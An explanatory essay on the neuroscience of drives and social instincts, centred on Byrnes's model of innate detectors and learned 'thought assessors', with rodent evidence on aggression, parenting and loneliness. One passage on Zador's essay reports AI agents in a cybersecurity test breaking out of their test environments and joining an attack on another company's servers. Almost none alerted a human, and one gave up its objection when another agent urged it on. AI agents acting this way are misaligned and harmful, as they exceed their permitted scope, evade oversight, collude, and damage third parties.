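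The genome can distinguish neurons in other ways, however. Shuvaev and colleagues labelled some of their neurons by position, and a growing brain also has chemical gradients that mark position. The mouse atlases describe adults, so they could miss cell differences that guided wiring early in life and then disappeared.

It is harder to infer a simple algorithm from a small number of cell types. Artificial networks often use a single kind of unit throughout, whether their training procedure is simple or elaborate. In a brain, the complexity could be in how synapses change or in how areas connect. The cerebellum has a repetitive structure and relatively few types of neuron, yet neuroscientists still don't agree on whether all of it performs the same computation.

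Having many cell types doesn't guarantee complicated logic either. Langlieb and colleagues found that the genes that best distinguish cell types are unusually likely to encode chemical messengers called neuropeptides. Some hypothalamic types may therefore differ more in which neuropeptides they release than in how their inputs trigger the release.

The atlases therefore support Byrnes's claim about drives better than his claim about the cortex. Chen and Macosko conclude that neuroscientists can't count on shared circuit principles in the steering subsystem and will have to study thousands of cell types exhaustively. That is a reason to expect slow progress on drives, but it doesn't support the idea that the cortex will be quick to understand.

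### One cortical algorithm or many

Cortical uniformity is the hypothesis that the whole cortex runs variants of one algorithm, which would make it easier to understand. Byrnes strongly believes this hypothesis. In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, he writes that anyone who really understood how one area of the neocortex works would be well on the way to understanding all the others.

One of Byrnes's arguments concerns the layers of the cortex. Most of the human cortex has six layers, but some older parts have three, and in places one kind changes gradually into the other. He points out that a programmer can shrink parts of a learning network to nothing and still have a working network at every step. Nobody could gradually turn a sorting program into an unrelated program and keep it useful throughout.

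He also uses uniformity as evidence for learning from scratch. If the areas for vision, speech and planning run nearly the same algorithm, their different skills presumably come from different inputs and training signals. In experiments that support this, Mriganka Sur's group rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets into the pathway for hearing. The animals' auditory cortex developed neurons that responded to lines at particular angles, as neurons in the visual cortex do, although their arrangement was less orderly. The ferrets could also use this area to see.

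The main evidence against strict uniformity is that cortical areas differ visibly in the thickness of their layers, the shapes of their neurons and their long-range connections. Parts of the primate visual cortex also have more than six layers. In 2016 Matthew Glasser and colleagues used brain scans to divide the human cortex into 180 areas in each hemisphere. They distinguished the areas partly by their activity and connections, and since they scanned adults, learning could have produced some of those differences.

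Learning is less likely to explain differences in cell types. In 2023, Nikolas Jorstad and colleagues compared eight areas of the human neocortex and found the same 24 broad groups of cells in all of them, but in widely varying proportions. The primary visual cortex stood out, with many more neurons in one of its input layers and some specialised inhibitory neurons of its own. These findings fit one basic design with local changes better than 180 separate designs, but they don't show how much the local changes matter.

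Byrnes treats such differences as settings, comparable to the learning rates and layer sizes that an engineer chooses for a neural network. He accepts that the settings could be fairly complicated, but a builder could copy many of them from published neuroscience and might not need them all. Some infants recover fully from damage to part of the brain, and some people live independently and hold a job without a cerebellum. If every area had ten important settings, 180 areas would need 1,800 numbers, which is small for an engineering project. But nobody is likely to know which ten to measure without already having a rough idea of the algorithm.

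Byrnes's case for simplicity doesn't depend on uniformity, though. He argues that a general learner has to rely on regularities found almost everywhere, such as recurring patterns and things being made of other things. Humans invented quantum mechanics, which has nothing to do with the problems our ancestors faced. Byrnes can imagine a learner built on a few broad principles doing this, but not one built on countless special tricks.

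The argument works well against a cortex made up entirely of narrow skills, but less well against a general learner with a lot of machinery to make it fast and reliable. A simple principle can also take a long time to discover. Natural selection takes a few sentences to explain, yet naturalists had studied living things for centuries before Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace worked it out. Byrnes allows that researchers might need a hundred years to understand the learning subsystem well enough to build one.

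## How a fixed circuit could respond to learned concepts

Suppose neuroscientists found a small group of cells in the hypothalamus that makes people feel bad when a friend is upset. They still couldn't copy it into a machine, because they wouldn't know how that information reaches those cells. A person might find out from the friend's face or from a text message about a failed exam, and people have to learn what exams and text messages are. If Byrnes is right that the cortex learns from scratch, the genome can't specify which cortical neurons will come to represent "my friend is upset", so it can't wire them to the circuit in advance.

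### The symbol grounding problem

Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem, borrowing the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's term for the question of how symbols connect to things in the world. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), a preprint that sketches a solution, he describes a person's knowledge as one large structure of unlabelled patterns. Genes can narrow the search a little by sending sounds to one area of cortex and sights to another. But as he points out in the web version, hearing from Jun that Xiu thinks you're cute feels very different from hearing that Fang does, even though both pieces of news contain the same kinds of data.

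In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes argues that a learning algorithm needs a "ground truth" to find the right neurons, meaning a signal that indicates when its answer is right. A child's brain can learn to connect "Granny is crying" with a feeling only if something else sometimes produces a useful signal at the same moment.

Byrnes admits that there may be no way for a fixed circuit to respond to learned concepts, in which case the cortex can't learn from scratch in the way he thinks. A nativist could say that evolution built concepts such as friend and rival into the cortex and wired the drives directly to them. Byrnes therefore needs a workable mechanism to defend his whole division of the brain, not only to explain compassion.

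### From a crude cue to a general reaction

His mechanism starts with an innate detector that responds to a simple cue. For example, a spider detector in the brainstem might react to small, dark things that skitter, and make a person flinch. It would also react to some centipedes and miss a spider that kept still. This is the best-supported step, since mice flee from a growing dark disc the first time they see one and newborns turn towards faces.

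A thought assessor is a learned predictor that receives signals from the cortex and estimates whether one particular innate reaction is about to happen. One assessor might predict flinching, another goosebumps and another crying. The steering subsystem then signals whether the reaction occurred, and the assessor adjusts its connections to reduce its error.

In a simple version, a flinch counts as 1 and no flinch as 0, and each encounter closes half the gap between the prediction and the result. The connection from the cortical pattern for "spider" starts at 0 and rises to 0.5 after one encounter, 0.75 after two and 0.875 after three. If a pattern is active just as often when nothing happens, such as the one for "wallpaper", its connection ends up near 0. The genome doesn't need to specify which neurons represent spiders, because the assessor learns which neurons predict the flinch.

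The prediction can then spread to cases the detector would miss. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, Marblestone explained why people shudder when someone tells them there's a spider on their back. The innate detector can't process the sentence's meaning, but the cortex can, and the sentence activates some of the same patterns as the sight of a spider. The assessor has already learned to respond to those patterns, so it predicts a flinch.

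Finally, the steering subsystem can act on the prediction as if the detector had fired. It can trigger the flinch, raise the heart rate and send the cortex a negative reward, so the person learns to stay out of the cellar.

Brains certainly contain some predictors of this kind. Rats, for example, learn to freeze at a tone that comes before an electric shock, and this learning depends on the amygdala. According to Marblestone, Byrnes proposes perhaps hundreds or thousands of these assessors, covering the signals behind every innate social behaviour. Nobody has shown that so many exist or that they are the main link between concepts and drives, and Marblestone told Patel that the theory is very speculative.

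### Laughter, from tickling to jokes

Laughter is one of Byrnes's most detailed examples. In *A Theory of Laughter*, he proposes an innate circuit that makes an animal laugh and feel more energetic and less worried when its hypothalamus and brainstem receive some evidence of danger and, at the same time, stronger evidence of safety.

He combines this with an older theory that laughter signals play. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Humor* traces this signal to mock fighting among apes. Young animals chase and wrestle each other as practice for real fights, and a play signal makes them less likely to mistake the game for an attack.

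In a baby, both conditions can come from simple cues. Fingers on the ribs or neck startle it, while a parent's familiar voice signals safety. An assessor learns to predict the laugh, and soon the baby laughs when the fingers start to wiggle, before they touch it. A few years later, a father who pretends to be a monster can make the child laugh from across the room. If he is too convincing, the evidence of danger outweighs the evidence of safety and the child screams instead.

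Adults laugh at threats that exist only in words, such as embarrassment, confusion or a broken taboo. In a joke Byrnes discusses, a hunter phones the emergency services because his friend has collapsed. The operator tells him to make sure the friend is dead, and then hears a shot. In an emergency, "make sure he's dead" means "check", but on a hunting trip it can mean "finish him off". Byrnes thinks the listener flips between these two readings, only one of them alarming, several times a second. Bodily arousal takes a second or two to fade, so the signals for danger and safety overlap and set off the same circuit as tickling.

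Most of the experimental evidence comes from rats. Jaak Panksepp noticed that when adolescent rats played, one often pinned the other on its back for two or three seconds. *Crying With Laughter* describes how he later imitated this by hand. Rats made the most 50-kilohertz chirps, which are too high for people to hear, when he and Jeffrey Burgdorf tickled them all over and pinned them four to six times in 15 seconds. Panksepp and Burgdorf suggested that these chirps are the rat equivalent of laughter.

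*Effects of reduced kinematic and social play experience on affective appraisal* found that rats with less experience of play responded to tickling as positively as other rats, although individuals varied a lot. Rats whose cortex has been removed can also play in much the same way as other rats. Both results suggest that the basic reaction to tickling is innate and doesn't depend on the cortex. However, Byrnes couldn't find any direct measurements of whether rats without a cortex still chirp.

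Marblestone writes in *Asterisk* that researchers have found the laughter circuits in tickled rats, but Byrnes is more cautious. A 2023 study by Gloveli and colleagues identified part of the periaqueductal gray, a region of the midbrain, as important for laughter in rats. Using human brain scans, *When laughter arrests speech* also found activity there, and in the hypothalamus, when experimenters tickled people's feet. But Byrnes is looking for the cells further upstream that combine signals of danger and safety, and he says he can't tell which they are.

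One candidate for the laughter cells is the parvafox nucleus, a small cluster in the hypothalamus. Destroying it cut rats' chirping by more than 90%, but other experiments link its cells to defence, so it might provide only the evidence of danger. The researchers might also have accidentally damaged the real laughter cells next to it. *The extraordinary enigma of ordinary tickle behavior* says neuroscientists still know very little about how tickling works in the brain.

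The account of adult laughter rests mostly on everyday observation, and it's hard to test because almost any conversation contains some hint of risk. Byrnes jokes that readers who offer counterexamples will end up accusing him of unfalsifiability. But he has revised the theory once. It used to include a third condition, that the person must be in a social situation, partly because the psychologist Robert Provine had found that people laugh about 30 times less often when they are alone. Byrnes dropped it after an autistic reader said it didn't match their experience and he realised that, with that condition, his later work on social instincts would imply that autistic people never laugh.

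### Reading another person's feelings

Compassion is harder to explain than laughter because it depends on what someone else feels. A detector can respond to a face or a voice, but no simple cue indicates that a colleague is disappointed about a promotion.

Byrnes starts with the overlap between thoughts about oneself and thoughts about others. A person learns that a punch in the stomach makes them cringe. The cortical pattern for "his stomach is getting punched" shares some neurons with the pattern for "my stomach is getting punched", so the cringe assessor responds weakly to both. Byrnes calls this response a transient empathetic simulation. It is involuntary and lasts a fraction of a second. It doesn't have to involve kindness, since a person could enjoy a rival's pain through the same process.

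But ordinary learning would remove this response. Suppose the assessor outputs 0.3 when you see a man get punched. Nothing has hit you, so the correct output is 0. If each correction halves the error, the output falls to 0.15 the next time, then to 0.075, and soon disappears.

*Neuroscience of human social instincts* answers this with involuntary attention and changes in learning rate (how much an assessor adjusts after each error). Byrnes gives the example of someone daydreaming about a singer when their brainstem detects a spider. If the assessor learned from whatever the person was thinking, it would connect the singer with fear. Instead, the brainstem forces the cortex to attend to the spider, and the assessor learns only while the person is paying attention to what they see.

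For thoughts about other people, he proposes a signal in the steering subsystem that means roughly "I am thinking of another person". Innate detectors for faces, voices and touch trigger it at first, and a thought assessor later extends it to people who aren't present. When the signal comes on, it briefly stops the cortex from attending to the thinker's own body. The cortex's model of feelings can then settle on whatever fits the other person.

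His example is Zoe, a tyrannical boss. One assessor uses what an employee sees as input, and learns that Zoe's arrival is stressful for the employee. Another uses the cortex's model of feelings, and learns only while the employee is attending to their own body. If Zoe looks stressed, the second assessor responds to her stress. Its learning rate is zero then, so the mismatch with the employee's own state doesn't train the response away. The steering subsystem can therefore receive both the employee's reaction to Zoe and an estimate of how Zoe feels.

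### Compassion, spite and the wish to be liked

Byrnes then adds a circuit that turns the estimate into a reward. He presents it as a diagram, but one could write it roughly as

reward = F × S × P

where P is how good or bad the other person seems to feel, S is how much seems to be at stake, and F is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy. Suppose a neighbour and a boss are both friends (F = 1) and both seem miserable (P = −1). If S is 0.5 for the neighbour and 2 for the boss, the rewards are −0.5 and −2, so the boss's misery feels worse. If the boss were an enemy (F = −1), the reward would be +2, which is schadenfreude. Byrnes thinks several other circuits set F, and that one of them might move it towards "friend" when good things happen in someone's company.

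Byrnes argues that the same circuit makes people care what others think of them. It responds most strongly when someone makes eye contact, turns to face you or says your name, and at those moments the other person is usually thinking about you. Because the circuit rewards you for other people's pleasure at those times, you learn to want them to be pleased with you. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he calls the two results Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward, and attributes pride and much norm-following to Approval Reward.

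He also uses this to explain why some people are kind but indifferent to status, and others the reverse. Someone who hardly reacts to a distant voice but does react to eye contact will get most of their practice while other people are thinking about them, so the wish to be admired will grow stronger than compassion. He suggests that many autistic people may have the opposite experience, because they find eye contact overwhelming and avoid it.

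Byrnes says he is less confident about the later parts of the proposal. He considers the innate detectors and the assessors settled, feels "pretty good" about the roles of attention and learning rate, and calls the circuits for particular social instincts speculative and oversimplified at best. The anatomy is also mostly guesswork. He suspects, but doesn't know, that the signal for thinking about another person is in the medial preoptic hypothalamus, and he is unsure which chemical messengers would control attention.

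If the proposal is right, it slightly weakens his claim that neuroscientists must work out each drive separately. He thinks all human social instincts use the same four ingredients: innate detectors, assessors, control of attention and learning, and transient empathetic simulations. Understanding how these produce compassion would make it easier to work out the desire to be feared, which he thinks works in a similar way. But he also expects play, loneliness, love and other drives to have separate circuits, and understanding the shared ingredients wouldn't be enough to work out what triggers each drive.

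The proposal also makes compassion depend partly on the learning subsystem. An engineer who copied the circuit into a machine would have to give it the right inputs from the machine's own model of the world. The engineer would also have to decide when the circuit's assessors should learn, a problem Byrnes hasn't solved. Reactions that experience doesn't confirm may fade if the assessors keep learning, but assessors that stop learning may become unreliable as the machine's concepts change.

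A reader raised a version of this problem about goslings, which become attached to a mother-like object 13 to 16 hours after they hatch. Byrnes had suggested that an assessor learns what the mother looks like during those hours and then permanently stops learning. The reader pointed out that the rest of the gosling's brain keeps changing, so the assessor could stop recognizing her. Another reader replied that a mother goose's appearance hardly changes. The problem would be harder for a machine that keeps revising its concept of a person.

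### Separate teaching signals in birds, flies and mice

The theory requires the brain to send different training signals to different learning systems, and animal research supports this part. Young songbirds memorise an adult's song and then practise it thousands of times. Marblestone reports that their dopamine neurons signal whether each note came out closer to the remembered song or further from it. The reward therefore depends on something the bird has learned, much as Byrnes thinks human social rewards do.

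In 2023 Andrea Roeser, Jesse Goldberg and colleagues found that when male zebra finches sang alone, dopamine signals about mistakes went to a part of the striatum that specialises in song, while signals about water went there and elsewhere. When a male courted a female, his dopamine responses to both mistakes and water became weaker, and the song area responded to her calls instead. The same neurons can evidently send different learning signals depending on which drive is most important at the time.

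The fruit fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each responding to its own mix of the fly's internal state and outside cues, so even a tiny brain can have many such signals. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) cites a related result in mammals. In 2019, Ben Engelhard, Ilana Witten and colleagues recorded from dopamine neurons in mice navigating a virtual maze. Different groups of neurons carried information about different things, such as the mouse's position or speed, as well as about reward.

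These findings weaken the case for a single reward signal in the brain that reaches every learner equally. They don't show that any of the signals trains an assessor for a social concept. The songbird is the closest case, and Marblestone's suggestion that it first builds an assessor for "my song matches my tutor's" is an interpretation of the recordings.

### How a few wants could control a large brain

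Zador, whose earlier work stressed how much of behaviour is innate, has also written about how drives control what an animal learns. In *What AI can learn from hunger* (2026), an essay in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, he argues that a small set of wants keeps control over a much larger cognitive system, and that AI developers should learn from this.

He begins with an incident in July 2026, when about 1,200 AI agents at OpenAI were taking a cybersecurity test. They broke out of their separate test environments, and roughly 700 of them joined a several-day attack on the servers of another company, Hugging Face. Almost none of the agents tried to alert a human. One wrote that they shouldn't do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, but went back to work when another agent urged it on.

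Zador uses the incident to separate knowing from caring. He says a system knows about a harm if it holds that information in any form, and cares only if the information affects its behaviour. By this definition the agents knew about the harm but didn't care, and the same would be true of a brain that had a perfect concept of a friend's distress but no connection from that concept to a drive. The symbol grounding problem is therefore partly a question of how knowing becomes caring.

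Hunger shows how a small circuit might keep control of behavior with little information. A person can learn about restaurants, wages and supermarket loyalty cards, but the hunger cells in the hypothalamus need only a signal of whether the body is short of food. These cells influence which of the person's plans get rewarded, so the person can use new knowledge about food to satisfy hunger. In Byrnes's model, assessors would do the same for social drives by linking new concepts to a fixed set of signals.

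But hunger is an unusually easy case. The body can measure its own energy supply, and eating soon corrects a mistaken prediction. The body can't similarly measure whether a friend is happy, which is why Byrnes needs the more elaborate mechanism involving attention and learning rates. The number of wants may not be small, either. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) describes the brain's values as many partly independent mechanisms that judge different aspects of a situation at once. Even hunger doesn't always determine behavior, since people can fast to death for a cause.

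### Predictions that could refute the model

Some of the model's predictions are specific enough to test without a better map of the brain. Researchers could trace the inputs to the part of the rat's periaqueductal gray that Gloveli's team identified. Byrnes expects them to find a group of cells, probably in the hypothalamus, that combines signals of danger and safety and triggers laughter. If a thorough search of the hypothalamus and brainstem found no such cells, his account of laughter would be wrong.

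An easier test would be to tickle rats that have no cortex and record their chirps. Byrnes guesses that they would chirp roughly as usual. If they played normally but never chirped, the innate circuit would apparently need the cortex even for the simplest kind of laughter.

The signal for thinking about another person should be active both when an animal sees a companion and when a learned sign leads it to expect one. To find this signal, Byrnes suggests locating an innate face detector and checking each place it sends its output. Cells that responded to the sight, sound and smell of a companion, but never to a learned sign that one was coming, would fit the idea of an innate detector but count against the idea that an assessor extends it.

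The claim about learning rates is riskier. Byrnes expects at least two assessors for bodily arousal, probably one in the amygdala that learns from what a person sees and one in the medial prefrontal or cingulate cortex that also responds to other people's feelings. The second should stop learning, or nearly stop, when it responds to someone else's feelings. If researchers found that the second assessor's cells kept learning at full speed at those moments, Byrnes would need another explanation for why empathy persists.

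He predicts that people with weak arousal responses, such as thrill-seekers, tend to want status more than they feel compassion, though he hasn't checked this and doesn't consider it a strong prediction. He also predicts that social instincts can respond directly only to what someone seems to feel, not to what they see or think, because the steering subsystem has signals for pain and arousal but none for learned concepts such as saxophones. An innate social reaction that depended on another person's line of sight or beliefs, with no feeling involved, would contradict this.

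## What rodent studies of social drives show, and how far they apply to humans

Nearly everything neuroscientists know about the cells behind social drives comes from mice and rats. Small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus and brainstem can trigger fighting, make males care for pups, or make an animal seek company. Much of the mapping that Byrnes wants is already under way if humans inherited the same circuits, but if human social drives are mostly new, researchers could finish mapping these circuits in mice and still not know how to program compassion.

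### Switching cells on and off

A typical experiment starts with a marker, a gene that is active in the cells of interest but in few of their neighbours. Researchers inject a virus that carries the instructions for a light-sensitive protein and is designed so that only cells with the marker make the protein. They can then make those cells fire by sending light down an optical fibre, a technique called optogenetics. Other proteins let them silence the cells with light or a drug.

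Researchers also need to know what the cells do when nobody interferes. They can record through fine wires, or make active cells glow and film them through a microscope small enough for a mouse to wear on its head. *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state* explains that the microscopes help because some earlier methods averaged the signal from a whole group of cells, which hid the differences between them.

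Turning cells on can reveal a circuit for biting or grooming without revealing a drive, so researchers also test whether the animal likes the stimulation. A mouse moves freely between two chambers, and light turns the cells on only while it is in one of them. If the mouse avoids that chamber, the cells' activity is presumably unpleasant. This test comes closest to what Byrnes wants to know.

### Attack and mating

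In *Functional identification of an aggression locus in the mouse hypothalamus*, Lin, Boyle and colleagues (2011) looked for the cells behind attack in male mice. They studied a part of the ventromedial hypothalamus that has only about 10,000 neurons, according to NYU Langone Health's *The Circuitry of Sex & Aggression*. The region is so small and deep that all the recording wires reached it in only 5 of 30 mice.

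In those five males, the team recorded 104 cells while another mouse visited the cage. Forty-three cells fired more when the visitor was male, and on average their firing rose as the encounter moved towards a fight. Five of them responded only during the attack. Many cells also responded to females at first, but of the 35 that fired more while a male sniffed a female, 23 fired less when he mounted her.

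Lin and colleagues then used light to switch the cells on. Eleven of 16 males attacked a female or a castrated male within about five seconds, though male mice rarely attack either. Six of eight attacked an inflated glove if someone moved it. The same light had little visible effect on a mouse that was alone, so the cells seem to make a male ready to attack rather than control his muscles directly. When the team silenced the cells in 33 males, fights started later and were shorter, and a quarter of the males didn't attack at all, but mating was normal.

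In 2014 the same laboratory narrowed the search to cells with an oestrogen receptor. Caltech reported that strong stimulation of these cells made a male attack, while weak stimulation made him sniff and mount. The researchers could switch one mouse from mounting to fighting by slowly turning up the light used to stimulate the cells. The effect also depends on the animal's sex and strain. According to *Ventromedial Nucleus of the Hypothalamus Neurons Under the Magnifying Glass*, activating such cells makes females of one laboratory strain attack, but prompts sexual behaviour in females with a different genetic background.

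The medial preoptic area, further forward in the hypothalamus, is important for mating. Goldman (2023), in *Stanford Medicine scientists locate key brain circuit*, reports that a pathway into this area controls sexual arousal, mating and the pleasure of mating in male mice.

Salay, Tsao and Anderson (2025), in *A circuit that integrates drive state and social contact to gate mating*, studied how an aroused male mouse chooses when to mate. When they stimulated preoptic cells, the male sang whether or not he had company, but he mounted only after touching something, which could be a ball or a toy mouse. He still mounted in the dark, but not when his face was numbed. Doris Tsao also leads Astera's neuroscience programme, so at least one prominent researcher works on both of Byrnes's subsystems.

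To find where the brain combines arousal and touch signals, the team held each mouse's head still while a robot arm brought an object to its face. They recorded 2,300 neurons in nine regions of 14 mice. In one small part of the thalamus, about 40 per cent of the cells responded more strongly to stimulation and touch together than to either alone, compared with 5 to 15 per cent elsewhere. In most of those thalamic cells, the combined response was greater than the sum of the two separate responses. For example, if arousal alone raised a cell's firing by 2 spikes a second and touch alone raised it by 5, both together would raise it by more than 7.

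The cells responded to a ball much as they did to an anaesthetised mouse, so touch alone does not identify a mate. The male's rule for mounting is crude, and most of it could be written in one line of code: mount if aroused and touching something. It usually works because a male is normally aroused by a female nearby, and she is probably the next thing he touches.

### Care of the young

Virgin male mice usually attack pups, but fathers look after them. In 2014 Zheng Wu, Catherine Dulac and colleagues at Harvard traced parental care in both sexes to medial preoptic cells that make galanin, a chemical messenger. Killing these cells made males and females worse at caring for pups. Activating the cells in virgin males stopped the attacks and made them groom the pups.

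Four years later, Johannes Kohl and others in Dulac's laboratory sorted the galanin cells by where they send their signals. One pathway controlled grooming, another made mice more willing to cross a barrier to reach pups, and another reduced their interest in other adults. The barrier experiment is the best evidence of a drive, because the mice worked harder to reach the pups.

In mice, some cells involved in parental care lie close to cells that promote aggression towards pups. *Integration of hunger and hormonal state* describes medial preoptic cells in female mice that help to produce this aggression when the female is hungry. Her reproductive state determines how likely she is to become aggressive, because the cells respond to the balance between two sex hormones. An engineer who wanted to copy a mouse's parental instinct would therefore need to know exactly which cells to copy and what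 activates each of them.

### Loneliness

Dulac's laboratory has also looked for the cells that make mice seek company. Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, separated adult sisters for up to five days, then measured their contact during a ten-minute reunion. In all six strains tested, mice sought more contact after longer separations. The effect stopped growing at about five days, and an hour together was enough to satisfy them.

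The team found two groups of cells in the medial preoptic nucleus. One group was active while a mouse was alone and stopped firing when her companion returned, and the other did the opposite. Hunger and physical restraint didn't activate either group. Using light to switch on the first group, the isolation cells, made mice seek contact even if they already had company, and they avoided the chamber where this happened. They preferred a chamber where light switched on the second group, the reunion cells.

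Touch mattered most. Blind mice missed company as much as sighted ones. Mice that spent three days behind a perforated divider could hear and smell their sisters, but afterwards they were as eager for contact as mice that had been alone. Running 30 times through a tunnel lined with soft cloth partly satisfied the need for contact. The cloth reduced activity in more than 90 per cent of the 15 isolation cells the team could identify in those recordings. These mice came from the most sociable strain, but mice from a less sociable strain didn't prefer the cloth tunnel to a bare one.

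The divider result fits poorly with Byrnes's idea that learned predictors extend an innate signal. A mouse has presumably learned that her sister's smell goes with her sister's touch, so the smell should bring some relief. Byrnes could answer that three days is long enough for the mouse to learn that a smell from behind a divider doesn't lead to touch. Recording the reunion cells in the first few minutes behind the divider would test that answer.

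Matthews, Nieh and colleagues (2016), in *Dorsal Raphe Dopamine Neurons Represent the Experience of Social Isolation*, found that some brainstem cells are also involved. After mice spent 24 hours alone, the connections that excite these cells were stronger. Moving mice to a new cage with their companions had no such effect. When the team activated the cells, mice spent more time near an unfamiliar young mouse, but they avoided places where they had received the stimulation. Wanting company while feeling bad is roughly what people mean by loneliness. Silencing the cells prevented the usual rise in sociability after isolation but made no difference to mice that had not been isolated.

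Members of the same group later found that the wish for company and the bad feeling partly depend on different pathways. In *Separable dorsal raphe dopamine projections mimic the facets of a loneliness-like state*, Lee, Matthews and colleagues (2025) made mice more sociable by stimulating the cells' connections to one part of the amygdala. Stimulating connections to another part made mice avoid a place, but this result came from 14 stimulated mice and 8 controls and only just passed the usual statistical threshold. So loneliness in a mouse involves at least two groups of cells, in the hypothalamus and the brainstem, each with several outputs. That fits Byrnes's expectation that drives will take a long time to map.

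An engineer could already imitate the basic rule that Liu and colleagues found. A discomfort signal would rise, up to a limit, while nothing touched the machine, and fall during contact. But the rule doesn't account for what the other animal wants, so a robot that followed it might hold on to someone who was trying to leave.

### Animals without a cortex

If these drives come from the hypothalamus and brainstem, animals without a cortex should still have at least the simplest forms of them. Experimenters have tested this by removing the cortex from newborn animals and watching them grow up.

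In 1992 Sergio Pellis, Vivien Pellis and Ian Whishaw reported that rats raised without a cortex had play fights about as often as other rats, but defended themselves differently and were less likely to roll onto their backs. Panksepp's group found that such rats pinned each other less often but were still keen to play. The cortex apparently affects how young rats play more than whether they want to.

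In 1981 Michael Murphy, Paul MacLean and Susan Hamilton removed the neocortex from newborn hamsters, which still grew up to play, mate and raise young. When the researchers also destroyed older cortex near the midline and part of the hippocampus beneath it, hamsters didn't develop play and were worse mothers. Byrnes puts all this tissue in the learning subsystem. He could say that the hamsters still had the drives but couldn't organise their behaviour, as a mother must do to keep track of several pups, for example. But the experiment can't rule out that the drives were partly in the tissue the researchers destroyed.

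A few children are born with fluid in place of most of their cortex, a condition called hydranencephaly. In 2007 the neuroscientist Björn Merker described five of them after spending a week with their families. They smiled, laughed and cried, and responded differently to familiar people than to strangers. When an adult they knew played with them, their smiles could build to excited laughter. This is some of the best evidence that basic social reactions in humans don't need much cortex. It isn't conclusive, because these children often keep some cortical tissue and Merker observed them without running a controlled test.

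All these animals and children also had other parts of Byrnes's learning subsystem, such as the striatum. The cases show that some social drives survive the loss of most of the cortex, but not that the hypothalamus and brainstem alone can produce them. They are also no test of the drives that matter most to Byrnes's argument. According to his theory, an animal without a cortex couldn't feel sorry for an absent friend because it would have no concept of the friend.

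### Evidence that human circuits are similar

The ancestors of mice and humans separated some 80 to 90 million years ago, but the hypothalamus has kept much of its layout. *The Role of the Lateral Hypothalamus in Violent Intraspecific Aggression* reports that researchers have linked fighting within a species to roughly the same part of the hypothalamus in every species studied so far, including humans.

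In 2025 John Tadross and colleagues published a map of the human hypothalamus based on more than 430,000 cells. Most types of neuron had a good match in mice, but a group that suppresses appetite differed considerably, even though hunger is one of the oldest drives and the one neuroscientists have studied most. The researchers matched cells by the genes they use, so matching cells could still receive different inputs.

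Loneliness has been easier to compare in living people. In 2020 Livia Tomova and colleagues kept 40 volunteers alone for ten hours and then showed them pictures of people enjoying each other's company. The volunteers' midbrains responded more strongly than usual, much as they responded to pictures of food after ten hours without eating. Lee and colleagues cite this as a parallel to their results in mice, although a brain scan can't show which cells are responsible.

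The most direct human evidence comes from patients with electrodes in their brains. Chen and Macosko cite cases of despair, shame and extreme generosity as signs that the steering subsystem produces complex emotions. In the case of despair, from 1999, Boulos-Paul Bejjani and colleagues were treating a 65-year-old woman with Parkinson's disease. They stimulated a point in her midbrain just below the one that improved her movement. She began to cry and said she no longer wanted to live. The feeling lifted within about 90 seconds after they turned the current off.

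Parvizi, Veit and colleagues (2022), in *Complex negative emotions induced by electrical stimulation of the human hypothalamus*, stimulated an area near the ventromedial hypothalamus, where Lin and colleagues had found the attack cells in mice. Their patient reported intense shame, sadness and fear, but no anger. They also ran sham stimulations, with no current, to check that the patient wasn't just responding to expectations.

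The patient's lack of anger may not mean that this region does something different in humans, because an electrode excites everything around it. Lin and colleagues couldn't make mice attack with electrodes either, and succeeded only when they used light to activate selected cells. When the light-sensitive protein spread into neighbouring parts of the ventromedial hypothalamus, the mice froze or fled. The patient's fear could have come from similar neighbouring cells.

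Shame is more surprising, since nobody has found a circuit for it in rodents. The hypothalamus may contain a signal that contributes to shame, but one patient is too little evidence to be sure. Parvizi and colleagues also found that pulses in the hypothalamus produced responses in the amygdala, the insula and several parts of the prefrontal cortex, so the patient's shame may have depended on learned associations in those regions.

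The generosity cases are weaker evidence. Deborah Amstutz and colleagues described people with Parkinson's disease, who commonly take drugs that increase dopamine signalling in much of the brain, so changes in their behaviour are hard to trace to one region.

### Evidence that human drives differ

Even if people and mice share a drive, different things may set it off. *Aggression Unleashed* describes receptors in the mouse's nose that detect substances such as male urine and can trigger aggression without any learning. Humans appear to have lost the use of one of the two smell systems that mice use for this. People get angry about insults, broken promises and damage to their reputation.

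The same problem arises with loneliness. A mouse that can hear and smell her sisters still needs to touch them, whereas people can get some relief from a voice. In a 2021 trial with 240 adults, Maninder Kahlon and colleagues found that four weeks of regular, friendly phone calls made people less lonely. In Byrnes's model, learning could explain the difference if people come to associate conversation with an innate comfort such as touch. But humans could also have an innate response to voices that mice lack. An engineer would need to know which explanation is right, because the machine's innate detectors would have to respond to the right thing before it could learn the rest.

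Drives can evolve quickly. Prairie voles usually form lasting pairs and raise their young together, whereas meadow voles mostly don't. Both belong to a group of voles that is only about two million years old, so such a difference can arise in less time than the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Even laboratory strains of mice differ in how much they miss company. Byrnes has said he is seriously concerned that human social drives may differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees.

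Prairie voles also show how easily researchers can misunderstand a drive. *Neurobiology of Loneliness, Isolation, and Loss* gives the standard account, in which the voles need the chemical messengers oxytocin and dopamine to form a pair bond. Much of the evidence came from drugs that block the oxytocin receptor, the molecule that lets cells respond to oxytocin. Voles given these drugs often failed to develop a preference for their mates. *The Neurobiology of Love and Pair Bonding from Human and Animal Perspectives* describes oxytocin signals in part of the striatum as a hub that coordinates several of the brain regions involved in bonding.

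In 2023 Kristen Berendzen, Devanand Manoli and colleagues used gene editing to breed prairie voles without a working oxytocin receptor. Both males and females still formed pair bonds, and mothers could give birth and nurse. The drugs that prevented bonding in earlier studies may have affected other receptors too, or the edited voles may have developed another way to bond as they grew up. Oxytocin probably still matters, since Annaliese Beery's group reported in 2025 that voles without the receptor took longer to form friendships.

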